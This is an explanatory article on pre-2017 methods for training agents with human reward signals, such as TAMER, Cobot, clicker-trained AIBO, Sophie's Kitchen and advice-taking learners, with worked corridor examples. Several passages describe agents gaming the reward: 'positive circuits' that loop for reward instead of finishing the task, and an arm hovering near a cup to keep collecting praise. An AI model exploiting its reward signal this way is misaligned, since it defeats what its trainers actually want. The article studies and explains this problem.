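# Interactive learning from human reward signals before 2017

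## How a person trains an agent with reward and punishment

Interactive learning from human reward is a form of machine learning in which a person watches a program or robot act and signals approval or disapproval, and the program changes its behaviour in response. Researchers call the program the agent and the person the trainer. The signals can be key presses, mouse clicks or spoken words such as "yes" and "no", as long as software can turn each one into a positive or negative number. Between the early 1990s and 2017, several research groups built such agents, but they disagreed about how an agent should interpret the number. As a result, two algorithms that receive identical key presses can end up with opposite behaviour.

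Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called this kind of training shaping, B. F. Skinner's term for rewarding an animal for successively better approximations of a target behaviour. In their formulation, an agent repeatedly receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. A trainer who knows what good performance looks like watches and occasionally sends a number that rates what the agent has just done. The agent has to use these numbers to find the behaviour that scores best by the trainer's standard, which it cannot observe.

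A person can also teach an agent by giving advice, such as "if an obstacle is near, turn left", or by demonstrating the task at the controls. Advice carries more information than a key press, but the advice-taking systems of the time often required the adviser to write in a programming or scripting language. Demonstration requires someone who can do the task, which rules out most people for tasks such as flying a helicopter. A trainer giving feedback only needs to tell good behaviour from bad, and can often do so without being able to explain what went wrong. Knox and Stone also expected feedback to reduce the number of trials needed, since a driving agent learning on its own would have to hit road barriers to learn about them.

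In the web experiments that Knox and Stone report in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), paid online workers taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the frog moved by itself about every 0.8 seconds. One key gave reward and made the screen flash blue; another gave punishment and made it flash red. The software counted the presses as +1 and −1, but the trainers did not know these values. They learned from the instructions that rapid presses made a stronger signal, that small delays did no harm, and that the frog should reach the water as fast as possible. The instructions included no rule about when to press. A trainer could reward every move that he or she would have made or press only when the frog arrived, and these two approaches produce very different numbers for the same aim.

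MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay between an event and a person's response at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If the agent moves every 0.8 seconds, a signal can easily arrive after the next move has begun. Every practical system therefore needs some method of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action a signal refers to.

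### The corridor example

A smaller example can be worked out by hand. A robot stands in a corridor, four steps from a door. At each moment it can take one step towards or away from the door, and going through the door ends the episode. The trainer wants the robot to leave as quickly as possible, so they give +1 for each step towards the door, including the last, and −0.5 for each step away. A robot that walks straight out therefore receives +1 four times.

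A real trainer would be less consistent than this one, pressing late, missing some steps, making mistakes and perhaps changing standards halfway through. But the imbalance between +1 and −0.5 is realistic. When Knox and Stone reviewed records of earlier experiments, they found that trainers generally gave more positive reward than negative, even to agents that were doing badly. A trainer with a −1 key would also average −0.5 for steps in the wrong direction by punishing every second one.

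### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most of these agents use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.

- A state $s \in S$ is a description of the agent's situation. In the corridor it is the number of steps left to the door, so the robot starts at $s = 4$ and the door is $s = 0$.
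- An action $a \in A$ is something the agent can do in a state, and the transition function $T(s,a,s') = P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that it leads to the state $s'$. The robot's steps always succeed, so $T(4, \text{towards}, 3) = 1$.
- A policy $\pi(s,a)$ is the rule by which the agent acts, written as the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$, with $\sum_a \pi(s,a) = 1$.
- A reward function $R(s,a)$ is a fixed rule that gives a number for each state and action. If the trainer's signals count as reward, then $R(s,\text{towards}) = 1$ and $R(s,\text{away}) = -0.5$.
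- The return is the sum of reward over time, $G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, and it is what a reinforcement learning agent tries to make as large as possible on average.
- The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1]$ sets how much future reward counts in that sum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward three steps ahead counts for $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of its face value. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic.
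- The state value is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$.
- The action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows its policy afterwards, $Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s')$.
- The advantage is the difference between the two, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$: how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.
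- An episodic task ends at a goal or a failure after some number of steps $N$, so its return is a finite sum, $G = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$.
- A continuing task has no end, and its return runs on for ever, $G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$.

The corridor task is episodic, but a designer could make it continuing by sending the robot from the door straight back to its starting place and counting reward without a break. Knox and Stone did this with their maze, so reward given after the agent reached the water could still add to the value of moves it made before getting there.

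Suppose the robot is three steps from the door, its policy is always to walk towards the door, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of its state is $V(3) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. If it first steps back, it receives −0.5 and moves to $s = 4$, where the value is 3.44, so $Q(3,\text{away}) = -0.5 + 0.9 \times 3.44 \approx 2.60$. The advantage of stepping back is about −0.11. For a myopic robot, the same step has an action value of −0.5 and the state has a value of 1, so the advantage is −1.5. The trainer gives the same rewards in both cases, but the disadvantage of stepping back is more than ten times smaller for the robot that looks ahead.

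### The learning objective and the task objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that defines the task, so the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return. If the function is badly written, the fault lies in the specification. A human trainer does not write a reward function, but has an aim in mind and presses keys to try to convey it. For this reason, Knox and Stone's 2009 paper removed the reward function from the task description and left the person as the only judge of good and bad behaviour.

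Knox and Stone later distinguished the task objective from the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the agent does not know it. The learning objective is what the designer builds the agent to maximise, for example the discounted sum of future human reward for a chosen discount factor $\gamma$. Performance can then be measured by how well the agent maximises its learning objective or by how well the resulting behaviour serves the trainer. An agent that does well on the first measure may still do poorly on the second.

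In the corridor, a robot can maximise its learning objective without ever reaching the door. At $\gamma = 1$, walking straight out from $s = 3$ yields a total reward of 3, whereas stepping back first and then walking out yields $-0.5 + 4 = 3.5$. Pacing back and forth forever yields even more. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

An agent that is better at maximising human reward can therefore be worse at learning the task the trainer intends. Knox and Stone found an example in a version of their maze that had a pit as well as the water. They set $\gamma = 0.99$, treated the task as episodic, and compared an agent that planned almost perfectly with one that planned less well. More of the weaker planners reached the water ten times. The groups were small, with 16 and 14 trainers, and the researchers only suspected that the weaker planner did better because it was less likely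 to find loops that earned more reward than finishing. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the learning objective had matched what the trainers wanted.

A designer can close the gap by asking trainers to fit their feedback to the algorithm, or by fitting the algorithm to the feedback people naturally give. Trainers do adapt to some extent, but making sure that no loop in the maze ever earned a net positive reward would be closer to programming. Knox and Stone preferred to fit the algorithm to the feedback, which requires the designer to have a view of what the feedback means.

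### Five readings of the same numbers

In the corridor, the +1 and the −0.5 could mean any of the following.

- A reward to maximise: the numbers are payoffs, and the robot should find the behaviour that collects the largest discounted sum of them.
- Advice about the next action: the trainer presses the key to steer what comes next, so that +1 amounts to "carry on that way".
- A judgement to predict: each number is the trainer's verdict on the step just taken, and the robot should learn to forecast the verdict and choose the step with the best forecast.
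- Evidence about the right action: each signal makes it more or less probable that walking towards the door is correct, by an amount that depends on how often the trainer makes mistakes.
- A comparison with current behaviour: +1 means that the step was better than what the robot usually does at that point, so the same step should earn less once it has become a habit.

MacGlashan and colleagues mainly distinguish methods that treat feedback as a quantity to maximise from methods that treat it as a comment on behaviour, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad". They put TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in 2009, in the second group. The distinction is less clear mathematically, because TAMER fits a function of state and action to the trainer's numbers, just as if it were learning a reward function. It then picks the action that scores highest. A reward-maximising agent with a discount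 factor of $\gamma = 0$ does the same, since its action value $Q$ equals the reward $R$.

How far ahead an agent should look, which the designer controls through the discount factor $\gamma$, depends on what the trainer's rewards mean. If they are payoffs, raising $\gamma$ leads to better planning. If they are judgments from a trainer who has already considered where each step leads, adding up future rewards counts the future twice. The designer cannot determine which interpretation is right from the algorithm alone.

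Reading the feedback as a comparison with the agent's recent behavior raises a different difficulty, because the feedback values in the corridor example would then change as the robot learned. A trainer who gave feedback this way would stop giving +1 once the robot walked to the door every time. The other methods assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving, but MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on human trainers and found it false.

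### Timeline

Work on giving advice to reinforcement learners came before work on training them with a person's criticism. Clouse and Utgoff put a teacher alongside a reinforcement learner in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Maclin and Shavlik built a learner that took suggestions in a simple programming language, described in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) and more fully in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996). *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching agents with spoken instructions, describes the history as a move from using a person's criticism directly as reward to using it as information about the policy, which is about right for feedback.

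Researchers began training agents with reward from people in the early 2000s. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, described Cobot, a program in an online chat community that learned from its users' rewards and punishments. At about the same time, two groups borrowed clicker training from animal trainers, who use a clicking sound to mark good behaviour. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied it to Sony's robot dog AIBO, and Blumberg and colleagues, in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, applied it to a simulated dog. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people use a reward signal. Trainers in their simulated world, Sophie's Kitchen, rewarded the robot's past actions but also tried to guide its next ones.

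Knox and Stone developed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008 and 2009. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced policy shaping, which treats feedback as direct labels on the policy, and a first algorithm for it called Advise. In January 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a comparison between an action and the agent's current behaviour. In June of that year, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people choose between two short clips of behaviour instead of scoring single actions, and the agent maximises a reward function fitted to their choices.

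## Human feedback as a reward to maximise

The simplest way to train an agent with a person's signals is to feed them into an unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the programmed reward. Knox and Stone describe Cobot, the chat-room program, as a system of this kind. The robot in Sophie's Kitchen, by Thomaz and Breazeal, was similar, except that it added the person's reward to a reward from the task.

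Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, shows how this works. The agent keeps an estimate of the action value for every state and action, and after each step it revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the human signal that followed the action, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the bracket are the signal and the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If their sum is greater than the old estimate, the estimate rises.

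Suppose a second trainer in the corridor gives +1 when the robot goes through the door and otherwise does nothing. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first time the robot leaves, the step through the door gets a value of 1. On the next walk, the step before it gets $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, although the trainer has never rewarded that step. By the end of the fourth walk, the values of stepping towards the door are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the estimates favour the right direction from the start. Researchers call this backing the reward up to earlier actions.

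For this trainer, treating the signal as a reward to maximise is correct. The +1 marks an outcome, and the algorithm works out which steps lead to it. The original trainer, who gives +1 for every step towards the door, has already identified those steps. Adding up that trainer's signals can produce the positive circuits that Knox and Stone identified in tasks with a goal in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

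### Clicker training

Animal trainers also have trouble timing rewards. A dog that sits may be standing again by the time the treat reaches its mouth. Feng (2016) notes that a delay between a behaviour and its consequences slows an animal's learning of new behaviours, but that in laboratory studies, a signal given during the delay that predicts the consequence can reduce this effect. A clicker, a small metal device that makes a short, sharp sound, provides such a signal.

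Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer describe clicker training in a patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, which covers the method they used on Sony's robot dog AIBO. The trainer first clicks and gives a real dog a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites it. The trainer can then use the click to guide the dog. To teach it to spin clockwise, the trainer clicks at the slightest turn of the head to the right, later only when the body begins to turn, and gives the treat after a full spin. The trainer adds a command word only after the dog has learned the movement. From then on, the dog has to perform exactly the right behaviour to earn a click and a treat.

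Psychologists call the treat a primary reinforcer because the animal already wants it, and the click a secondary reinforcer because it gains its value from the treat that follows. Similarly, the step before the door in the corridor gains its value of 0.9 from the reward that comes after it.

Clicker training was popular, but the evidence that it taught dogs new behaviours better than treats alone was largely anecdotal, according to Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues in *The click is not the trick*. It appealed to robot designers mainly as a way to teach rare behaviours. Kaplan and Oudeyer first built a prototype that performed random behaviours while the trainer waited for the right one and then named it. When the robot had many behaviours to choose from, the wait was too long.

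Robots had been shaped in this way before. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that started with a set of innate behaviours, each a sequence of actions with conditions for starting them. Well-timed reinforcement changed these sequences, and the robot learned several tasks from the same starting set.

On AIBO, the word "good" served as the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" served as the treat. The robot could learn the meaning of "good" by hearing it before the treat more than 30 times. A quicker method was to press its left front foot twice, which made the software register the next stimulus as the click. AIBO's ready-made behaviours formed a graph, with a probability for each move from one behaviour to another. When the robot heard "good", it tried behaviours close to the current one in the graph. When it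 received the treat, it stored what it had just done and waited for a command word.

Kaplan and Oudeyer illustrate the method with digging, which the robot seldom did by itself:

1. The robot sits down, and the trainer says "good", since AIBO digs from a sitting position.
2. It tries a behaviour linked to sitting and pushes with both front legs. The trainer stays silent.
3. It lifts its left front leg as if to wave. Digging uses that leg, so the trainer says "good" again.
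4. It digs, and the trainer says "Bravo!" and then the command word.

The robot cannot yet tell whether the command refers to digging or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. When it next hears the command, it performs the whole sequence. If it gets no treat, it tries shorter versions until it gets one.

The trainer gives this robot rewards, but the robot does not maximise their sum. It uses "good" to direct a search, much as a player uses "warmer" in a children's game. A Q-learning robot that counted every "good" as +1 might have learned that alternating between sitting and waving brought more reward than digging. The patent also describes a version in which "good" makes the preceding move between behaviours more likely in future, which is closer to reinforcement learning but still does not sum future reward. The method relies on the robot's graph matching the trainer's idea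 of which behaviours are close to each other, and Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledge that people can disagree about this.

Blumberg and colleagues' simulated dog could learn sequences of actions and associate them with spoken cues. Knox and Stone found this system especially interesting, but they noted that neither Blumberg's group nor Kaplan's had evaluated its dog with an explicit performance measure, and that it was unclear whether either method would work on more complex tasks. Kaplan and colleagues argued only that clicker training could be a promising technique for pet robots. Both projects showed that a person could teach a trick with a well-timed signal, but neither project reported figures for comparing this way of learning with another.

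### Cobot

Cobot is the best-documented early attempt to treat human signals as reward. It learned from users of LambdaMOO, who had not signed up to be trainers. LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990, was a text-based virtual world laid out as a mansion. Its users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. Cobot connected as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people.

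From September 1999, Cobot only responded to others. It became popular because it recorded who did what to whom and answered questions about these interactions. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of events in the room directed at Cobot rose from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000 after users gained access to these statistics. On 10 May 2000, the researchers enabled Cobot to act unprompted and to learn from rewards which actions people wanted.

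Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- staying silent
- starting a topic, in four versions: proposing sports, proposing politics, or quoting a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe*
- starting a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces a sentiment and others sign up to it, in two versions that took either a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation
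- commenting on the mood of the room, for example that it was quiet
- introducing two users whom it had never seen interact.

Users could type the verbs "reward" and "punish" at any time. The software also counted some verbs that people already used on each other, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. It credited each signal to Cobot's most recent unprompted action, then backed it up to earlier states and actions in the standard way. Cobot's actions were minutes apart, so credit assignment was much easier than for a frog that moves every 0.8 seconds. Some errors remained because Cobot still answered questions and returned greetings, so a hug for a good answer might be credited to an unrelated roll call.

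The most important design decision was to learn a separate value function for each user. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for the people in the room. The researchers gave three reasons. First, users differ in their tastes, so who is present matters more than almost anything else about a situation. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 rewarded or punished actions a month, and a single learner would have needed far more of it to represent the presence or absence of some 250 people. Third, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

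For each user, the state included how active the user was, how many of the people present were the user's regular companions, what kinds of verb the user had recently typed, which room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. Another feature was always on and captured the user's preferences that held in all circumstances. The learning algorithm was a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It kept one weight per action for each feature, and a positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present.

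Isbell and colleagues logged the experiment until 10 October 2000. In those five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions. At least one user rewarded or punished 3,171 of these, about one in twenty, and 254 users took part.

#### What Cobot learned

For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to choosing among the nine actions at random, either because those users had given too little feedback or because they had no consistent preference. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 gave it on 50 or more.

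The researchers describe two of the most active trainers in detail. User M gave feedback on 594 actions, almost a fifth of all those that anyone rewarded or punished. Cobot's policy for this user chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 for a random choice. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for this user chose them with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. The entropy of a policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures how evenly it spreads its choices. It is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for a random choice among nine actions, and was 1.93 for User S and 0.03 for User M.

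When User M or User S entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted clearly towards that person's favourite actions, and it shifted back when the person left. The policy's ranking of the nine actions almost perfectly matched their ranking by User M's average rewards. This shows that the learner fitted its data, although the data were sparse and noisy. It is weaker evidence that people enjoyed the result, because the researchers judged the policy on the same rewards that had trained it.

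A few users had preferences that depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated itself. User C's preferences changed while others in the room were starting one roll call after another. User P followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. These patterns are plausible interpretations that the researchers drew from the learned weights and from watching the users.

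Years later, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, which used TAMER on a physical robot, credited Cobot with showing that human reward could adapt an agent to individual people. However, the experiment did little to test planning ahead. If the choice of action has no effect on what happens next, future reward adds the same amount to every action's value, so the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run, whatever the discount factor. Cobot's remarks must have had some effect on the conversation, but User M wanted roll calls in almost any situation, so a myopic agent would have learned the same preference.

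#### Drift, silence and falling reward

Cobot's average reward fell over time. Reinforcement learning researchers usually plot this measure to show that an agent is learning, and they expect it to rise. Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations for the fall, and both describe problems that recurred in this kind of training.

The first was drift in people's tastes. LambdaMOO users valued novelty highly, and a feature that delighted them at first could annoy them later. A reward function is supposed to be fixed, so an agent that learns from people whose tastes change has to keep adjusting to new rewards. The researchers based this explanation on their own experience of the community and admitted that drift was hard to quantify there.

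The second explanation was that users who had got what they wanted stopped responding, neither rewarding Cobot for doing the right thing nor punishing its occasional mistakes. The evidence for this was better. The researchers also plotted the total amount of feedback, whether positive or negative, and this fell too. If people had only been growing more dissatisfied, punishments should have kept the total up. For Users M and S, the amount of feedback declined even as Cobot's behaviour came to match what they had been rewarding.

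Average reward can fall because training has succeeded. For example, a user might reward each of the first ten roll calls with +1 and then stop, satisfied. After a hundred roll calls, the average reward per action would be 0.1, even though the agent had done what the user wanted throughout. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate and perhaps inappropriate measure of success, so they compared policies with users' preferences instead.

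Silence is a problem for the learning algorithm as well as for the researcher, because an algorithm that treats feedback as reward counts silence as a reward of 0. In the corridor example, the trainer rewards only the robot's exit. Once the robot has learned the values above, going through the door is worth 1, and stepping back from the last position is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the trainer is satisfied and says nothing at the next exit, and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of going through the door drops to 0.5. The next time the robot reaches the door, it favours stepping back, which has the higher value.

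Cobot did not lose User M's preference in this way, possibly because rewards and punishments both became rarer. If rewards for good actions and punishments for bad ones decline at the same rate, the average reward for each action moves closer to zero but the ranking of the actions stays the same. A trainer who stopped rewarding good actions but kept punishing bad ones would do more damage.

Isbell and colleagues could not settle such questions by repeating the experiment. They considered it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in LambdaMOO because its users lived all over the world and changed from month to month.

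### Training a prosthetic arm

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) used human reward for a task in which each movement affects the next. A myoelectric prosthesis picks up electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and its controller turns them into joint movements. The researchers wanted a controller that patients and clinicians could train without detailed technical knowledge of the task. With a simulated upper-arm prosthesis, occasional reward signals from a person were enough to produce successful controllers.

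Their algorithm was an actor-critic method, which has two parts that learn together. The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, and the actor chooses the action. After every step the critic computes an error,

$$\delta = h + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is positive when things have turned out better than it expected. A joint can move at any speed, so the actor cannot keep a list of actions and compare them. In the usual method for continuous actions, it draws a speed $v$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then shifts the mean:

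$$\mu(s) \leftarrow \mu(s) + \beta\,\delta\,\frac{v - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate. If the elbow happened to move faster than average and $\delta$ was positive, it will tend to move faster in that state in future. If $\delta$ was negative, it will tend to move more slowly.

The critic lets the actor learn from a sparse signal. A controller makes many small adjustments for each button press, so $h$ is 0 most of the time. Suppose the critic has learned a value of 0.5 for one arm position and 0.8 for another, from which approval usually follows. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from the first to the second gives $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$, so the actor learns from the movement even though the person gave no feedback. A method that learned only from the adjustment just before each press would ignore most of the arm's experience.

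The task probably helped too, because unlike the corridor, it has no door at which the reward stops. The wearer goes on using the prosthesis, so a controller that collects as much reward as possible for as long as possible does close to what the trainer wants, provided that the trainer approves of the arm only when it is moving or resting as intended.

Human reward is not always safe to maximise, even in continuing tasks, which have no end point. Knox and Stone (2013) found in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* that people's generally positive reward still caused problems in these tasks when the agent concentrated its learning updates on the states around it. A trainer who kept praising a robot arm for nearly reaching a cup could similarly teach it to hover just short of the cup.

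## Human feedback as advice about the next action

The algorithms behind Cobot and the prosthetic arm credited every signal to something the agent had already done. But a person who sees a robot hesitate in front of a door may press the reward key to make it go through. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) separate these two uses by time. Feedback is an evaluation of the agent's past actions, while guidance is a form of advice about its future ones.

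An evaluation of −1 shows an agent that its action was bad, but the agent still has to find a better one. The advice "go left" names the better action without showing how much better it is. A reward-maximising agent can use an evaluation directly, but its designer has to decide how advice should change the policy.

### A trainer who supplies actions

Clouse and Utgoff let a trainer supply actions while the agent was learning a task from an ordinary reward function. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, credit them with one of the first proposals for combining a teacher with an actor-critic learner, and explain how the advice reaches the policy:

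1. The trainer supplies an action $u$, which affects what the agent does.
2. The environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$ from the task.
3. The critic computes its error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, as in the prosthesis but without a human signal.
4. The actor moves its usual action $\mu(s)$ towards the trainer's action in proportion to that error, roughly $\mu(s) \leftarrow \mu(s) + \beta\,\delta\,(u - \mu(s))$.

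The actor therefore learns to follow advice only if the critic rates the outcome as good. This protects it from a bad trainer, but can also keep it from learning from good advice. Suppose the door in the corridor gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and all the critic's values start at 0. The trainer orders a step towards the door from $s = 3$. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so the actor learns nothing from a correct order. If the critic wrongly values $s = 3$ at 0.5 and $s = 2$ at 0.2, the error is $0.18 - 0.5 = -0.32$, and the actor moves away from the correct action. Rosenstein and Barto point out that the method is most likely to go wrong early in learning, when an agent most needs advice.

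Their own design adds a direct correction:

$$\mu(s) \leftarrow \mu(s) + \beta\,\big[\,k\,\delta\,a_E + (1-k)(u - \mu(s))\,\big]$$

Here $a_E$ is the random variation the agent adds to its action to explore, and $k$ is its degree of autonomy, from 0 to 1. At $k = 0$ the agent copies the trainer, and at $k = 1$ it learns only from reward. In one test, the agent had to steer a ship through a current, and the adviser was a simple program that always pointed the ship straight at the goal. The program took 1,111 seconds to get there, while the fastest possible route takes 536.6 seconds. The agent reached the goal on its first trial by following the program, then improved on the program's route as its autonomy grew.

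Rosenstein and Barto also had a person use a mouse to guide a simulated robot arm as it inserted a peg into a slot. After 5 to 10 trials, the agent could propose movements of its own. However, an agent that follows advice too closely can do no better than its adviser, and Rosenstein and Barto found that a supervisor's input could quickly undo what the agent had learned from reward.

### Rules built into the network

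An order such as "step towards the door" applies only when the trainer gives it. Najar and Chetouani call this contextual advice, because the agent has to infer from its current state when the advice applies. Maclin and Shavlik used rules that include their own conditions, so one piece of advice could cover many situations.

Their agent played a simple video game in which it moved and pushed objects in four directions, collected rewards and avoided enemies. It learned by Q-learning, with a neural network in place of a table of action values. The network's inputs described the agent's surroundings, and each output estimated the value of one action. An observer could write advice in a small programming language at any time during training. In *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of course slides on their 1994 paper, Nandivada (2000) gives an example: if an enemy is near to the west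 and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north.

A compiler turned each rule into new units in the network. The usual technique is to build a unit that becomes active only when all the rule's conditions hold. With two conditions, each input might have a weight of 4 and the unit a bias of −6. If both conditions hold, the total input is $4 + 4 - 6 = 2$, which the logistic function turns into an output of 0.88. If only one holds, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. A connection from this unit to "move east" raises the estimated value of that action whenever the rule applies.

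The second move in the rule requires memory because the agent should go north only after it has gone east. Maclin and Shavlik provided this memory by feeding the previous action and the previous activity of the rule's units back into the network as inputs. This also allowed loops, such as "keep pushing east and moving east until you are no longer surrounded".

After the compiler had added the units, Q-learning continued as before, using the task's reward to adjust their weights along with all the others. The agent could therefore revise the advice. A rule that led to poor results would lose influence, and the network could refine conditions that were slightly wrong.

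In their main experiment, Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, added one set of advice, and trained them for 2,000 more. The comparison agents had 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada's slides give these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
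| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Being surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Each set of advice raised the total reward, and some sets also improved the specific behavior they addressed. Agents with advice about eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many enemies as agents without advice, and those with advice about being surrounded survived longest. Agents ended up with about the same reward whether they received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. In their 1996 paper, Maclin and Shavlik also wrote that giving more advice later in training could bring further gains.

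These results depend on good advice and on an adviser who can write rules with explicit conditions. Most trainers in later studies had only a mouse or a few keys, and they could not tell the agent whether a signal was an evaluation or advice.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz and Breazeal built Sophie's Kitchen to find out what people mean by the rewards they send. Sophie, a simulated robot, had to learn to bake a cake, which meant putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The world had five objects and four locations, which gave about 10,000 states with two to seven actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

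The robot learned by Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. At any moment a trainer could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1. The trainer could also click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm ignored this mark, which was recorded only to show the researchers what the trainer had in mind.

Eighteen people with varied experience of machine learning took part. The researchers told them they could not give Sophie instructions, only feedback messages. Participants trained the robot for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one succeeded.

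Many of the trainers gave advice anyway. An object reward meant as an evaluation should concern the object the robot has just used, but for eight of the trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards did. Thomaz and Breazeal then looked at a case with only one interpretation, in which the robot faces the shelf and the trainer gives a positive reward for an empty bowl or tray there. Nothing useful has yet happened to that object, so the reward makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave such a reward at least once, and for well over half of the trainers, these made up a substantial share of their rewards to bowls and trays.

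In interviews, many trainers confirmed that they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should use next. Others did not understand how the robot interpreted these rewards. The experiment shows that telling people to give only feedback is not enough to stop them from giving advice. However, the interface may have encouraged pointing, since clicking on a bowl is a natural way to draw attention to it. The experiment therefore does not show how often people use a plain reward key to give advice.

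The trainers also changed their methods as they learned how the robot behaved. Many stopped using object rewards after noticing that these had no special effect. Overall use of reward increased over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many trainers were giving about one reward per action. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected them to give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users had. They suggest that people gave more rewards once they realised that the rewards were working. Unlike Cobot's users, the kitchen trainers also had a definite task and a payment that depended on it.

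### When advice goes to the wrong action

Suppose the robot's algorithm in the corridor credits advice to the last action. The trainer stays silent while the robot is doing well and presses +1 only to turn it round, meaning "go to the door". The robot uses Q-learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and all its estimates start at 0.

1. At $s = 3$ the robot happens to step away from the door, to $s = 4$. The trainer presses +1 to send it back. The algorithm credits the +1 to the step away, so $Q(3,\text{away}) = 1$.
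2. The robot steps towards the door, as the trainer wanted. The trainer is satisfied and says nothing. The estimate for this step becomes $Q(4,\text{towards}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, but only because it leads back to the place where stepping away earned a reward.
3. At $s = 3$, stepping away is now worth 1 and stepping towards the door is worth 0. The robot steps away again, and the trainer presses +1 again. $Q(3,\text{away})$ rises to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.81$.

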